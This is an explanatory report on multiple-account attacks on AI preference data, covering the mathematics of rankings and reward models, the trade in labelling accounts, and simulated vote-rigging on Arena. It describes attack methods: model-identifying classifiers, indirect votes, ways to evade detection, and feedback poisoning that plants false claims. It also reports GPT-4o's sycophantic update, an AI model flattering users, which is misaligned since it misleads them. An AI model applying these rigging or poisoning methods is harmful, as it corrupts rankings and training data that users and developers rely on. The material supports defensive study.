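# Multiple-identity attacks on human preference data for AI, and mechanisms that resist them

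## What is a multiple-identity attack on preference data?

Preference data are records of people's judgments, such as which of two answers they prefer, how many stars they give, or whether they press thumbs up or thumbs down. AI companies use these records to train and rank their models. In a multiple-identity attack, one person submits feedback under several accounts and so gains more influence or money than one person is supposed to have. The attack works because the software that collects feedback usually counts accounts and has no direct way to count people.

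Here, a rater is a person who gives feedback. An account is an identity under which feedback arrives, such as a registered login, a worker number on a labour platform or a browser session. If one rater controls several accounts, each one after the first is an extra account.

### From one click to a score

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how people vote on Arena, the public website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then chooses one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A vote for either model produces a comparison, which is a single judgement that one response is better than the other.

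One comparison is weak evidence, since people disagree and have off days. To turn many of them into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every item a score r and assumes that the chance of item i beating item j depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

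If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. With only two items, A and B, the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's. Suppose A and B have 50 wins each, so the gap is zero. Someone then adds 50 votes for A from extra accounts. The tally becomes 100 to 50, although honest raters are still evenly split. The gap rises to ln 2, or about 0.69, and the fitted model predicts that A wins two times in three. On the chess-style Elo scale that Arena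 uses for its scores, this is a lead of about 120 points.

On a public ranking the process stops there. Each AI model has one score, and the site sorts the models by it. In training, the score belongs to a single answer, and a second piece of software has to predict it. This is the reward model: typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. For each comparison, with r_c the score of the chosen answer and r_r the score of the rejected one, the developer computes a loss:

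$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss. If the model scores the chosen answer two points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is 2.13, and the comparison pushes the scores about seven times as hard. A vote that contradicts the model's current prediction therefore has more influence than one that confirms it, which helps honest votes correct the model but also lets dishonest votes distort it more.

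The developer then has the reward model score the AI system's answers and trains the system to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. Raters' choices therefore affect the answers that other people receive. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons or the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard calculations for both rankings and reward models don't account for who sent each comparison, so fifty votes from one person produce the same scores as identical votes from fifty people.

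### Where accounts come in

Paid annotation is the oldest of the three main routes. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers selected people with a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. In a group that small, one person would probably have found it hard to maintain a second account. In larger projects, developers have less direct contact with raters. Lambert describes contracts in which a vendor delivers weekly batches of comparisons over about six weeks, with a smaller contract costing around half a million dollars. The vendor is then better placed than the developer to know who controls each worker account. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other only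 about 73% of the time, so frequent votes against the majority are not enough to identify a fake account.

Attackers could also use the feedback buttons inside finished products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company judged that the user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It did not blame an attack; users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The small user trial that persuaded OpenAI to launch the update also included thumbs data, so the same kind of feedback influenced both the training and the decision to release.

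Public voting sites require the least from their visitors. Arena's *FAQ* invites people to cast as many votes as they like, though only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking. The French government's site compar:IA requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, which its team uses to fit a weekly Bradley–Terry ranking and also publishes as open data. A vote cast to change a ranking can therefore also end up in training data. When the compar:IA team surveyed people who had requested the data, 25 replied, and about a third of them had used it to train models. Arena shares conversation data with the companies whose unreleased models it tests, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

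If a site doesn't limit votes, a patient attacker can do a lot of damage from one account. Extra accounts become useful once the operator caps, discounts or inspects each account's votes, because the attacker can spread the same number of votes across enough accounts that none of them triggers these controls.

### What an attacker may want

One aim is to change how a model behaves. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, can plant false claims and insecure coding patterns in a model trained on that feedback. An attacker with this aim cares which answers win on a narrow topic and may not care about anything else.

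Another aim is to change a model's ranking. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a model's rank affects which model people choose to use, press attention, funding decisions and ultimately the developer's revenue. An attacker with this aim wants one model to win whatever the topic, so they have to work out which of the two unnamed answers came from it, or choose prompts on which it tends to do well.

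The remaining aim is to be paid more than once. A rater who spreads work over several accounts, which this report calls splitting, may collect several joining bonuses, get round a cap on tasks per worker, or return after a ban. This rater need not care which answer wins, but splitting can still harm the data. A buyer may order three judgements on the same pair of answers to catch mistakes. If one rater supplies all three, the buyer has paid three times for one opinion and will read the perfect agreement as a sign of quality.

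### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists found the same problem in networks of machines. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the forging of multiple identities by one participant, using a term suggested by Brian Zill, a colleague of Douceur's at Microsoft Research. Douceur wrote about peer-to-peer systems, which protect a file by storing copies on several computers that belong to different people. This protection fails if those computers are really one computer using several names. Douceur therefore distinguished the entity, which is the actual machine or person, from the identity, which is all that others on the network perceive.

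His main result is that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under assumptions that no large system meets. A newcomer can show that two identities are distinct only by doing something a single entity could not, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten participants. If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can take them one after another and pass as any number. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones does not prevent the attack either, because an attacker who holds enough accepted identities to meet the vouching requirement can add as many more as they like.

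Douceur also calculated that if a system can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities and each attacker can present g of them, it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of bad entities. For example, a method that tolerates 10% hostile rater accounts tolerates only 2% hostile people when each of them runs five accounts.

Unlike the systems Douceur studied, an AI company's platform has a central authority, the company itself, which could in principle ask every rater for a passport. But many raters would leave. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, thought that such a demand would doom most internet applications because users so dislike giving identifying information.

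### One voter against two

Conitzer and Yokoo approach the problem from economics, where a mechanism is any procedure, such as an election, auction or rating system, that turns people's stated preferences into a result. False-name manipulation means gaining by taking part in a mechanism under more than one identity. It is the Sybil attack studied in terms of incentives, by asking whether the extra identities benefit the person using them.

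The smallest example has three voters choosing between A and B by majority vote. One prefers A and two prefer B, so B wins two to one if each voter has one account. If the A supporter opens one extra account, the vote is tied and a coin flip decides it. With two extra accounts, A wins three to two. In general, a lone voter can outvote any number m of opponents by using m + 1 accounts. Feeding the same votes into the Bradley–Terry formula also reverses the result, moving A's score from 0.69 below B's to 0.41 above it.

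If we count the people whose preferred option wins, the manipulation has cut the number from two to one. The B supporters can respond by opening two extra accounts each, which puts B ahead by six to three, but the tally then measures how much trouble people will take to open accounts. The attacker doesn't need many accounts. Conitzer and Yokoo note that a test that stops a program from registering ten thousand accounts may be enough against spam, but that in a close vote it can be worth opening two or three accounts by hand.

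All three votes from the A supporter in this story are sincere, and the only false statement is the implied one that they come from three people. This separates false-name manipulation from misreporting, where someone with a single account states a preference they do not hold. Conitzer and Yokoo give the example of a rater who thinks a product deserves a 7, sees that the average is 6, and enters a 10 to raise it. In a subtler version found in rankings of AI models, which Fleisig and colleagues call strategic voting, a fan of model A votes for a weak model over A's closest rival even though the rival gave the better answer. An attacker can also combine the two kinds of manipulation by misreporting from twenty accounts.

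Collusion is different again, because it involves several real people. Majority rule between two alternatives resists it well. Everyone who prefers A already votes for A, so A's supporters can't do better by agreeing to vote differently. They would have to win over someone from the other side. One person with three accounts, however, can change the result by voting three times. Five colluding friends and one person with five accounts may look identical in a log of votes, but they require different remedies. A perfect check that each person holds only one account would stop the false-name attack but not the collusion.

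### Five properties of a rule

The theory of such attacks relies on a handful of properties, and majority rule has all but one of them.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody using a single identity can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Majority rule between two alternatives is strategy-proof because voting for the alternative you like less can never help the one you prefer.

A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by using more than one identity. The usual formal definition also requires strategy-proofness. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, as the three-voter example shows. Flipping a coin without looking at the votes is, because no vote affects the result, and theorems on voting rules show that false-name-proof rules can do little better. The concept first arose in auctions for bundles of goods, where a bidder can sometimes get a bundle for less by bidding for its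 parts under different names.

A rule satisfies *participation* if nobody is ever better off by staying away. Rules with a quorum can violate it. Suppose a new model replaces the old one only if at least three people vote and most of them favour the new one. So far, two people have voted, both for the new model. If a supporter of the old model now votes against the new one, the count reaches three and the new model wins two to one, whereas abstaining would have kept the old one. Staying away amounts to using zero accounts, so participation covers the choice between zero accounts and one, while false-name-proofness covers the use of additional accounts.

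A voting rule satisfies *neutrality* if it treats all alternatives alike. If every voter swapped A and B on their ballot, A and B would also swap places in the result. Majority rule with a coin flip for ties is neutral, but a rule that keeps the current model unless two thirds of voters prefer the challenger is not, because it favours the current model.

A voting rule is *anonymous* if its result depends only on which votes came in, not on who cast them, so two voters could trade ballots without changing the result. The term does not refer to secrecy. Majority rule is anonymous, while a rule that counts a doctor's vote twice on medical questions is not. Anonymity is fair when applied to people, but an online system can apply it only to accounts, so a rater's fifth account counts as much as somebody else's first.

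## Do people really run several accounts when they rate AI systems?

Some people do try to. Journalists have documented people buying and selling accounts on the platforms where AI companies pay for human judgments, and one man told them that a platform had blocked 40 of his accounts. On a public registry of AI agents, researchers linked most of the feedback to accounts that share a funding source. There is much less evidence that anyone has used extra accounts to steer a model or change a major ranking.

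### The trade in labelling accounts

Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts for AI training work. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged them. Sellers also advertise on WhatsApp and Telegram. The large labelling companies ban the resale of accounts, but internal documents show that Scale AI has fought fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years and that, to curb cheating, it barred users in some countries from projects.

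Much of the demand for other people's accounts comes from differences in pay. Outlier, Scale AI's labelling platform, hires worldwide and pays each country's customary rate, according to *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems. The same work therefore earns far more on an American or Spanish account than on an Indian one. To open an account, a worker enters a name, address and phone number, confirms the number, and supplies an identity document and tax details. The account is then "ready to task", and its owner can sell it to someone in Kenya or India, or keep it, let a "tasker" abroad do the work, and split the pay.

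Taskers hide their location with a residential proxy, a service that routes their internet traffic through a home connection in the right country. Ordinary VPNs also hide location, but platforms recognize their addresses and block them.

Two reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, tested this trade under false names. Posing as "Bartolome" with a Spanish phone number, they heard from "Felix", who was using a Kenyan number. Felix asked for Bartolome's personal details and began opening an Outlier account in his name through a Spanish proxy. The confirmation text arrived on the Spanish phone. Outlier then required a photo ID, and the reporters broke off contact. They also tried to buy a finished account. The seller took $100, asked for another $50 and never handed over the login.

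Next they posed as "Tudor" and offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work. One man in India tried to sell Tudor an account instead. The other six people Tudor spoke to were in Kenya, where Scale's older platform, Remotasks, had run a large operation until March 2024. Victor said he worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the pay. Jonathan, a mathematics specialist in Nairobi, said he had worked on an Italian account, and sent images showing dates, project names and the internet address of his Italian proxy.

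Jonathan's images are the best evidence in the investigation that someone did paid work under another person's name. Felix said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work, but that was a boast by a man looking for business partners, and the reporters' loss of $100 is a reason to distrust this market's advertising. The investigation shows that people openly seek and offer such accounts, but not how many of the accounts work.

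### Borrowed accounts and extra accounts

A rater who borrows an account does not necessarily use more than one. If Jonathan works only on one Italian account, a developer who wanted Italian opinions is misled but still counts him once. Account sharing can also make a platform undercount its raters. AlgorithmWatch notes that in online gig work, several members of a family may take turns on a single account.

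The clearest case of one person collecting several accounts is Mugo, another of the Kenyans who answered Tudor. He said he managed a team of taskers and complained that Outlier had blocked his 40 accounts for fraud, for reasons he couldn't work out. If his story is true, he controlled all 40 accounts, but his team presumably did much of the rating. The accounts could have reflected the opinions of anywhere from one person to forty, and the account records alone would not show how many.

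Bans can also lead to extra accounts. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contributors to a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and machine-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024. Some of those Scale caught returned using a VPN, presumably under new accounts. Such a person may never hold two working accounts at once, but a developer who discards everything from the banned account will still keep whatever the person submits from the new one.

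Jonathan used an Italian account to get the Italian rate of pay, which gives him no stake in how a model answers questions about politics or medicine. Victor believed that platforms suspend accounts mainly for poor work, so he had a reason to do the tasks properly. Country bans are meant to reduce cheating, but they may send some honest workers to the account sellers, because people in a barred country can get in only under somebody else's name. The trade is good evidence that platforms often don't know who is rating, but it does little to show that anybody is trying to change a model's behaviour. Someone who did want to change it could go to the same sellers.

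AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said it requires every contributor to pass identity verification, monitors behaviour in real time, and investigates suspicious accounts, deactivating them where necessary. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany said the company had begun banning significantly more people.

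Tighter checks have met resistance. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries on 27 October 2026 about Outlier's tracking of workers and its biometric checks. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. By early November, no regulator had established wrongdoing.

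### A count from public records

Outsiders can't count duplicate accounts on a private labelling platform, because only the company sees the payment details and connection logs. But anyone can read a blockchain's full record of transactions. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) used these public records in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* to examine every piece of feedback that accounts had left under ERC-8004 on three blockchains.

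ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and sometimes charge for them. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and reached two other networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Its reputation registry lets clients score an agent to help later clients decide whether to trust it. Each account is a wallet, an address that its holder can create freely. The registry rejects feedback from an agent's registered owner or operator, but the owner can create a second wallet and leave a review from it for a few cents at most.

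Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing their first payments. A new wallet needs some of the network's own currency to pay transaction fees, so someone has to send it a first payment, and that payment is public. The researchers followed these payments back from wallet to wallet and grouped reviewers whose funding came from the same source. If wallet A first funded reviewer B, and B first funded reviewer C, then B and C belong to the same group because both trace back to A. The researchers also grouped reviewers on two networks if the same address had funded them. They flagged the wallets in these groups as Sybils, removed their feedback and recalculated every agent's score.

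| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Wallets that left feedback | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of those wallets flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of scored feedback flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of those agents left with none after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

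Across the three networks, about 28,400 of 34,500 rated agents had feedback only from flagged wallets, so removing it left them with none. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum. On BNB Smart Chain it had lowered the median score by 9 points, so not all of the flagged feedback was favorable.

These percentages don't measure how many people held several accounts, because a shared funder isn't proof of a shared owner. When customers of a cryptocurrency exchange withdraw coins to new wallets, many of those wallets receive their first payment from the same address. Xiong and colleagues' stated rule excludes smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, as funders. But an exchange can pay out from an ordinary wallet, and its customers could then look like one group. The method can also miss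 someone who funds each of their wallets from a different source, because those wallets would have no funder in common.

The behaviour of particular groups is stronger evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 pieces of feedback, roughly three quarters of all feedback on that network. They submitted 6,295 of these in their busiest 24 hours, and almost three quarters of their scores were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine wallets with the same funder left 90 reviews of just three agents, and 89% of those reviews had a score of 100.

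A group of 80 wallets on Base behaved even more uniformly. One operator had funded them all through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. They are very unlikely to belong to 80 independent customers. The main count probably missed this group because it excludes smart contracts as funders, so it can flag too few wallets as well as too many.

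The motives of the people behind these wallets are less clear. On Ethereum, the pattern looks like promotion. Flagged wallets had rated 81% of the agents that offered a service through a valid registration file, and where such agents also had other feedback, the flagged reviews had raised the median score by about 16 points. On Base, the flagged wallets rated nearly everything, including 98.5% of the 11,800 rated agents that had no link to a registration file. A prospective client could not have learned from the registry what those agents did, so inflating their scores would deceive hardly anyone. Xiong and colleagues describe the activity on Base as large-scale automated seeding, and did not test whether manipulated scores had caused anyone financial loss.

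ERC-8004 feedback also differs greatly from the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Some of it records an agent's response time or revenue, and at least 98.7% of it on each network came without any evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. The registry had almost no barriers to entry, while a labelling platform asks for identity documents. The study is therefore strong evidence of what happens to feedback when accounts are nearly free and nobody checks them, but it can't be used to estimate how often people run several accounts on Outlier or ChatGPT.

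### What the operators of a public ranking have said

Votes on Arena are closer to ordinary preference data. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that the site's operators said in January 2025 that they were not aware of any attempts to manipulate the ranking. For the paper, researchers at Google and four universities attacked a simulated copy of the site. The researchers had told the operators about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on defences.

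The operators said only that they knew of no attempts. This is some evidence that there were none, since they had been looking at the problem for months and could inspect the real votes. But they also had a reputation to protect, and their means of spotting repeat voters were limited. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, but the planned logins and reCAPTCHA test had not yet been added. Without logins, it is hard to notice that one person has come back in another browser.

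LMArena later defended its ranking in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which answers criticism of how the site treats large AI companies' models but doesn't settle whether people cast fake votes.

Prediction markets have added another possible motive. Castle, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, points out that markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people bet on public metrics, including crowdsourced rankings, so a trader could profit from fake votes without any connection to an AI company. At least one anonymous forum user has claimed to have manipulated the Arena ranking while betting on it. Arena's operators disputed that such an attack would get past their defences. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the user ran several accounts, because a script can cast many votes without them.

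### Why the true rate is unknown

A platform can count only the extra accounts that it catches. Suppose it bans 200 accounts as duplicates. If its checks catch eight duplicates in ten, there were 250 duplicates and 50 remain. If they catch one in ten, there were 2,000 and 1,800 remain. The platform can't work out from the bans alone how many duplicates it missed.

A change in the number of bans is just as hard to interpret. When the student in Germany noticed more bans at Outlier, the cause could have been more cheating, better detection or a lower threshold for suspicion. In the last case, some of the banned workers may have done nothing wrong. The duplicate accounts that a platform catches are also likely to belong to careless people. Studying them shows how people get caught, but may reveal little about a patient person who runs four accounts, each with its own proxy and writing style.

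Counting advertisements for accounts doesn't show how common the practice is. One seller may post in twenty groups or advertise accounts that don't exist, and a private arrangement between two cousins never appears online.

A platform could get a better estimate by auditing accounts at random and checking who is behind each one. A video call would not be enough to detect a rented account, because an owner in Spain could answer it, show a genuine passport and hand the work back to a tasker in Nairobi. The platform would have to observe people as they work, which means more of the monitoring that has already drawn complaints.

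## How many false votes does it take to move a ranking or a model?

In simulated attacks on Arena's public ranking, a few hundred false votes lifted the lowest-ranked model four places, and about 3,000 took another model from fifth place to first. If Arena accepted only 20 votes from each account, one person would need 150 accounts to cast 3,000. Planting a false claim in a small language model took only one or two hundred pieces of feedback, which five or ten accounts with the same limit could supply. All of these results come from offline experiments, and some depend heavily on what the attacker knows.

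### Recognising a model by its answers

Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model's name appears, so an attacker who wants to promote one model can't rely on asking the models who they are. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, describes a way to identify the models without asking. The attacker prepares a set of prompts, sends each one to the competing models many times, and trains a simple classifier on the words in their answers. The attacker then enters the same prompts on the voting site and uses the classifier to guess which model wrote each answer.

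The researchers tested this on 22 models, collecting 50 answers from each model to every prompt. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier could tell most models' answers from the other models' answers more than 95% of the time. Math questions and non-English prompts tended to work best, because the models' answers to them differ most. The preparation cost about $440.

### Votes and interactions

Huang and colleagues then simulated attacks using 1.7 million real votes from the site. In each simulated interaction, the attacker sent a prompt and received answers from two randomly drawn models. The attacker voted for the target if the classifier recognised it, and otherwise left without voting. The researchers assumed that the classifier was right 95% of the time and recalculated the Bradley–Terry scores after every 1,000 interactions.

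It took 381 false votes to move Llama-13B from 129th and last place to 125th. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127, less than 0.2% of all the votes on the leaderboard. The first 322 votes moved it to fourth place, but reaching third took 2,367 in total. The researchers attributed this to GPT-4o, then in third place, which was hard to displace because it already had more than 77,000 votes.

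These vote counts leave out most of the attacker's interactions with the site. With 129 models drawn in pairs, each appears in only about one pairing in 65, so the attacker needed 24,000 interactions to cast the 381 votes for Llama-13B and 206,000 to cast the 3,127 for Claude. Promoting a newly released model would take fewer interactions, since the site shows new models more often.

### What the attack costs

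Huang and colleagues put the cost of an attack into a formula:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

N is the number of actions the attack requires, and m is the number one account can perform before the site blocks it or flags it as suspicious. The brackets mean rounding up, so the first term is the number of accounts times the price of an account. The second term is the cost of the actions, and the third is the one-off cost of the classifier. If the site has no defences, the attacker needs only one account and each action is almost free, so the attack costs little more than the $440 for the classifier.

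If the site allows 20 votes per account, an attack with 3,000 votes takes 3,000 / 20 = 150 accounts, and the 3,127 votes for Claude take 157. If the site instead allows 20 *interactions* per account, draws that end without a vote also count toward the limit, and the same attack takes 206,000 / 20 = 10,300 accounts.

The number of accounts an attacker needs also depends on whether the limit resets. At 20 votes a day, five accounts can cast 3,000 votes in a month. At 20 interactions a day, the attacker would need 344 accounts to complete 206,000 interactions in a month. A tight limit on interactions also affects honest visitors, many of whom chat without voting. The researchers suggest setting m from ordinary users' behaviour, for example at the median, but about half of those users exceed it.

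The operator can instead raise the cost of each action. If Arena ignored votes on prompts that somebody had already used, the attacker would need a new prompt and a new classifier for each interaction, at an estimated cost of $2.20 per interaction. An attack of 206,000 interactions would then cost about $453,000.

This defence assumes that a classifier works only on the prompts used to train it, and later work has undermined that assumption. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a single classifier to tell 25 models apart, which took a few hours on two graphics processors. They then collected 180 answers from three models through the real site, using prompts that the classifier had not been trained on. The classifier identified the correct model for 161 of the answers.

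### Helping a model without voting for it

An attacker who votes only when the target appears wastes more than 98% of their interactions. Min and colleagues realised that votes on other pairings are also useful to the attacker, because the Bradley–Terry model calculates all the scores together.

An attacker can raise a model's rank by voting only in comparisons that don't include it. Suppose models A and B have never been compared directly, but each has been compared with C 100 times. A won 60 of its comparisons and B won 62, so A's score is ln(60/40) = 0.41 above C's and B's is ln(62/38) = 0.49 above C's, which puts B first. If an attacker who favours A then casts four votes for C over B, B's record against C becomes 62 to 42, its lead over C falls to ln(62/42) = 0.39, and A moves into first place.

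Votes between other models can also raise the target's own score. If the attacker votes for C over a fourth model, D, C's score rises relative to D's. A's score rises with it, because A's record against C still puts A above C.

Min and colleagues tried to raise the rankings of six models by adding 20,000 votes to a simulated leaderboard of 129 models. Voting only for the target model raised it by four places on average, while casting the vote that most helped it in every pairing raised it by about ten. The second method still gained five or six places when the target never appeared in the pairings. In these tests, the attackers knew which models they were looking at. When Min and colleagues hid the models' identities in half of the pairings, the gain fell to between four and six places.

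A simpler version is to vote for the target and against its strongest rivals. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) simulated this on 140,000 votes that Arena released in July 2025. When the attacker voted only for OpenAI's o3, lifting it from fifth place to first took 45,800 interactions and 1,618 votes. Also voting against the three models that started at the top reduced the interactions to 22,200 but raised the votes to 3,066. Which method needs fewer accounts therefore depends on whether the site limits votes or interactions. With 20 votes per account, the first method needs 81 accounts and the second needs 154. With 20 interactions per account, the first needs 2,290 and the second needs 1,110.

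Cho and Kim warn that such figures are useful for comparing methods but don't show what attacking the real site would take. Their main contribution, a more accurate classifier, made little difference for o3, where a classifier that simply counted words did just as well. It helped more with a model that started in 45th place, cutting the interactions needed to reach first from about 85,000 to 65,000.

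### The Borda count and its weaknesses

Voting theorists have long known about this kind of manipulation. In the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose a voter's true ranking of five candidates puts A first and B second. If the voter moves B to last place, B loses three points. Fleisig and colleagues pointed out that a Bradley–Terry ranking implicitly follows the Borda count and suspected it would have the same weaknesses.

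One study tested vote rigging on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models, adding up to 10,000 false votes. In the slower of its two methods, the attacker recalculates the scores for both possible votes in each pairing and picks the vote that helps the target model more. This raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. In the faster method, which needs no calculation, the attacker votes for the target if it appears and otherwise votes for the worse model. This raised models by up to 15 places, but it got 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the slower method. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 false votes. The easiest models to promote were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores, because a small rise carried them past several competitors at once.

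The paper's largest figure, a gain of 45 places, comes from two other methods, neither of which uses insincere votes. One is to enter extra copies of a model that loses to the target but beats the target's rivals. A voter can't do this, however many accounts they have, unless the site lets them submit models. The other is to ask only the kind of question on which the target excels, then vote honestly. For example, Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added votes on Hungarian prompts.

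Someone with many accounts could easily use this second method. It needs no classifier, and a check for insincere votes would not detect it. An operator might notice a large number of questions in Hungarian, but the researchers got gains of up to 14 places with less conspicuous categories, such as questions that call for creativity or mathematics.

### Bigger boards and near ties

Fleisig and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset, from a quarter of its original size to double. The number of false votes needed for a given gain in rank grew roughly in proportion. Gaining two or three places takes 2% of the votes, which is 2,000 votes on a board of 100,000, or 100 accounts casting 20 votes each. On Arena's main text board, which has more than 5 million votes, the same share would be more than 100,000 votes and 5,000 accounts. Arena's coding and search boards are closer to 100,000 votes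 in size, so they are much easier targets.

| Simulated attack | Votes on the board | Interactions | False votes | Accounts at 20 votes each | Accounts at 20 interactions each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: 129th to 125th | 1.7 million | 24,000 | 381 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Huang and colleagues: fifth to first | 1.7 million | 206,000 | 3,127 | 157 | 10,300 |
| Min and colleagues: up about ten places | 1.7 million | 20,000 | up to 20,000 | up to 1,000 | 1,000 |
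| Cho and Kim: fifth to first, voting only for the target | 140,000 | 45,800 | 1,618 | 81 | 2,290 |
| Cho and Kim: fifth to first, also voting against rivals | 140,000 | 22,200 | 3,066 | 154 | 1,110 |
| Fleisig and colleagues: up two or three places | 100,000 | under 2,000 | under 2,000 | under 100 | under 100 |

Some published figures are far smaller. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that adding nine well-chosen votes to a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the top model, as was reversing three existing votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top of a ranking.

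These studies measure how close the leading models are to a tie. A real attacker can't reverse or delete other people's votes and can vote only on the pairs the site offers, whereas Oyarhoseini and colleagues could add a vote on any pair. The new leader's advantage may also be smaller than the margin of error. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place, two added votes put the lower model ahead, but it took 26 to put it ahead by more than the margin of error. A site that treats statistically indistinguishable models as tied would therefore be harder to manipulate, though 26 votes is still not many. These searches also don't show how many false votes a ranking is guaranteed to withstand, since a cleverer attacker might need fewer.

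### Looking for odd voters

Huang and colleagues designed a statistical test to catch accounts that favour one model. The operator estimates from past votes how often honest users vote for each model. The operator then multiplies the probabilities of all an account's votes to get the likelihood L of its whole record, and calculates T = −2 ln L, which is larger for more unusual records. The operator also simulates many honest voters and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as large. This threshold wrongly flags about one honest account in a hundred.

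The test works against an attacker who votes for the target and votes at random when the target is absent. But it fails if the attacker instead votes for whichever model is higher in the public ranking when the target is absent, because most of the attacker's votes then look like anybody else's.

The researchers propose publishing a slightly false ranking. The operator adds random noise to the scores before releasing them, so an attacker who copies the published order will favour some models that honest users don't. The operator knows both versions and can compare how probable an account's votes are under each. More noise makes such an attacker easier to catch, but it also puts more models in the wrong place, which makes the ranking less useful to the site's visitors. The noise would not expose an attacker who judges the other pairings honestly, because that attacker doesn't need the published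 ranking.

Min and colleagues found that an attacker could also evade the test by casting ordinary votes about 20% of the time. This cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%. They also tried suspending accounts that made the same choice many times in a row, such as abstaining whenever the target was absent. Even a limit of 100 identical choices in a row removed 80% of that attacker's gain.

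But these checks have little data on an account with few votes, and someone with several accounts can stop at 90 identical choices on one and switch to the next. A better detector lowers m in the cost formula, so the attacker needs more accounts.

Min and colleagues tested a filter that ignores which account cast a vote. It discards any vote against a model that past results gave more than a 70% chance of winning. The attacker still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter also discards genuine upsets, which honest voters should produce up to 30% of the time in such pairings and which would show that an old score was wrong.

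Fleisig and colleagues suggest limiting how many pairings a visitor can see without voting, and looking for accounts whose votes nearly always help the same model. They also tested a change to the Bradley–Terry calculation that gives more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With this change, the most places a model could gain through entering copies of models fell from 15 to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They left its effect on false votes for later study.

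### Changing what a model asserts

False votes on a ranking compete with every honest vote about the leading models, while an attacker who wants to influence training on one narrow topic may face no competing votes.

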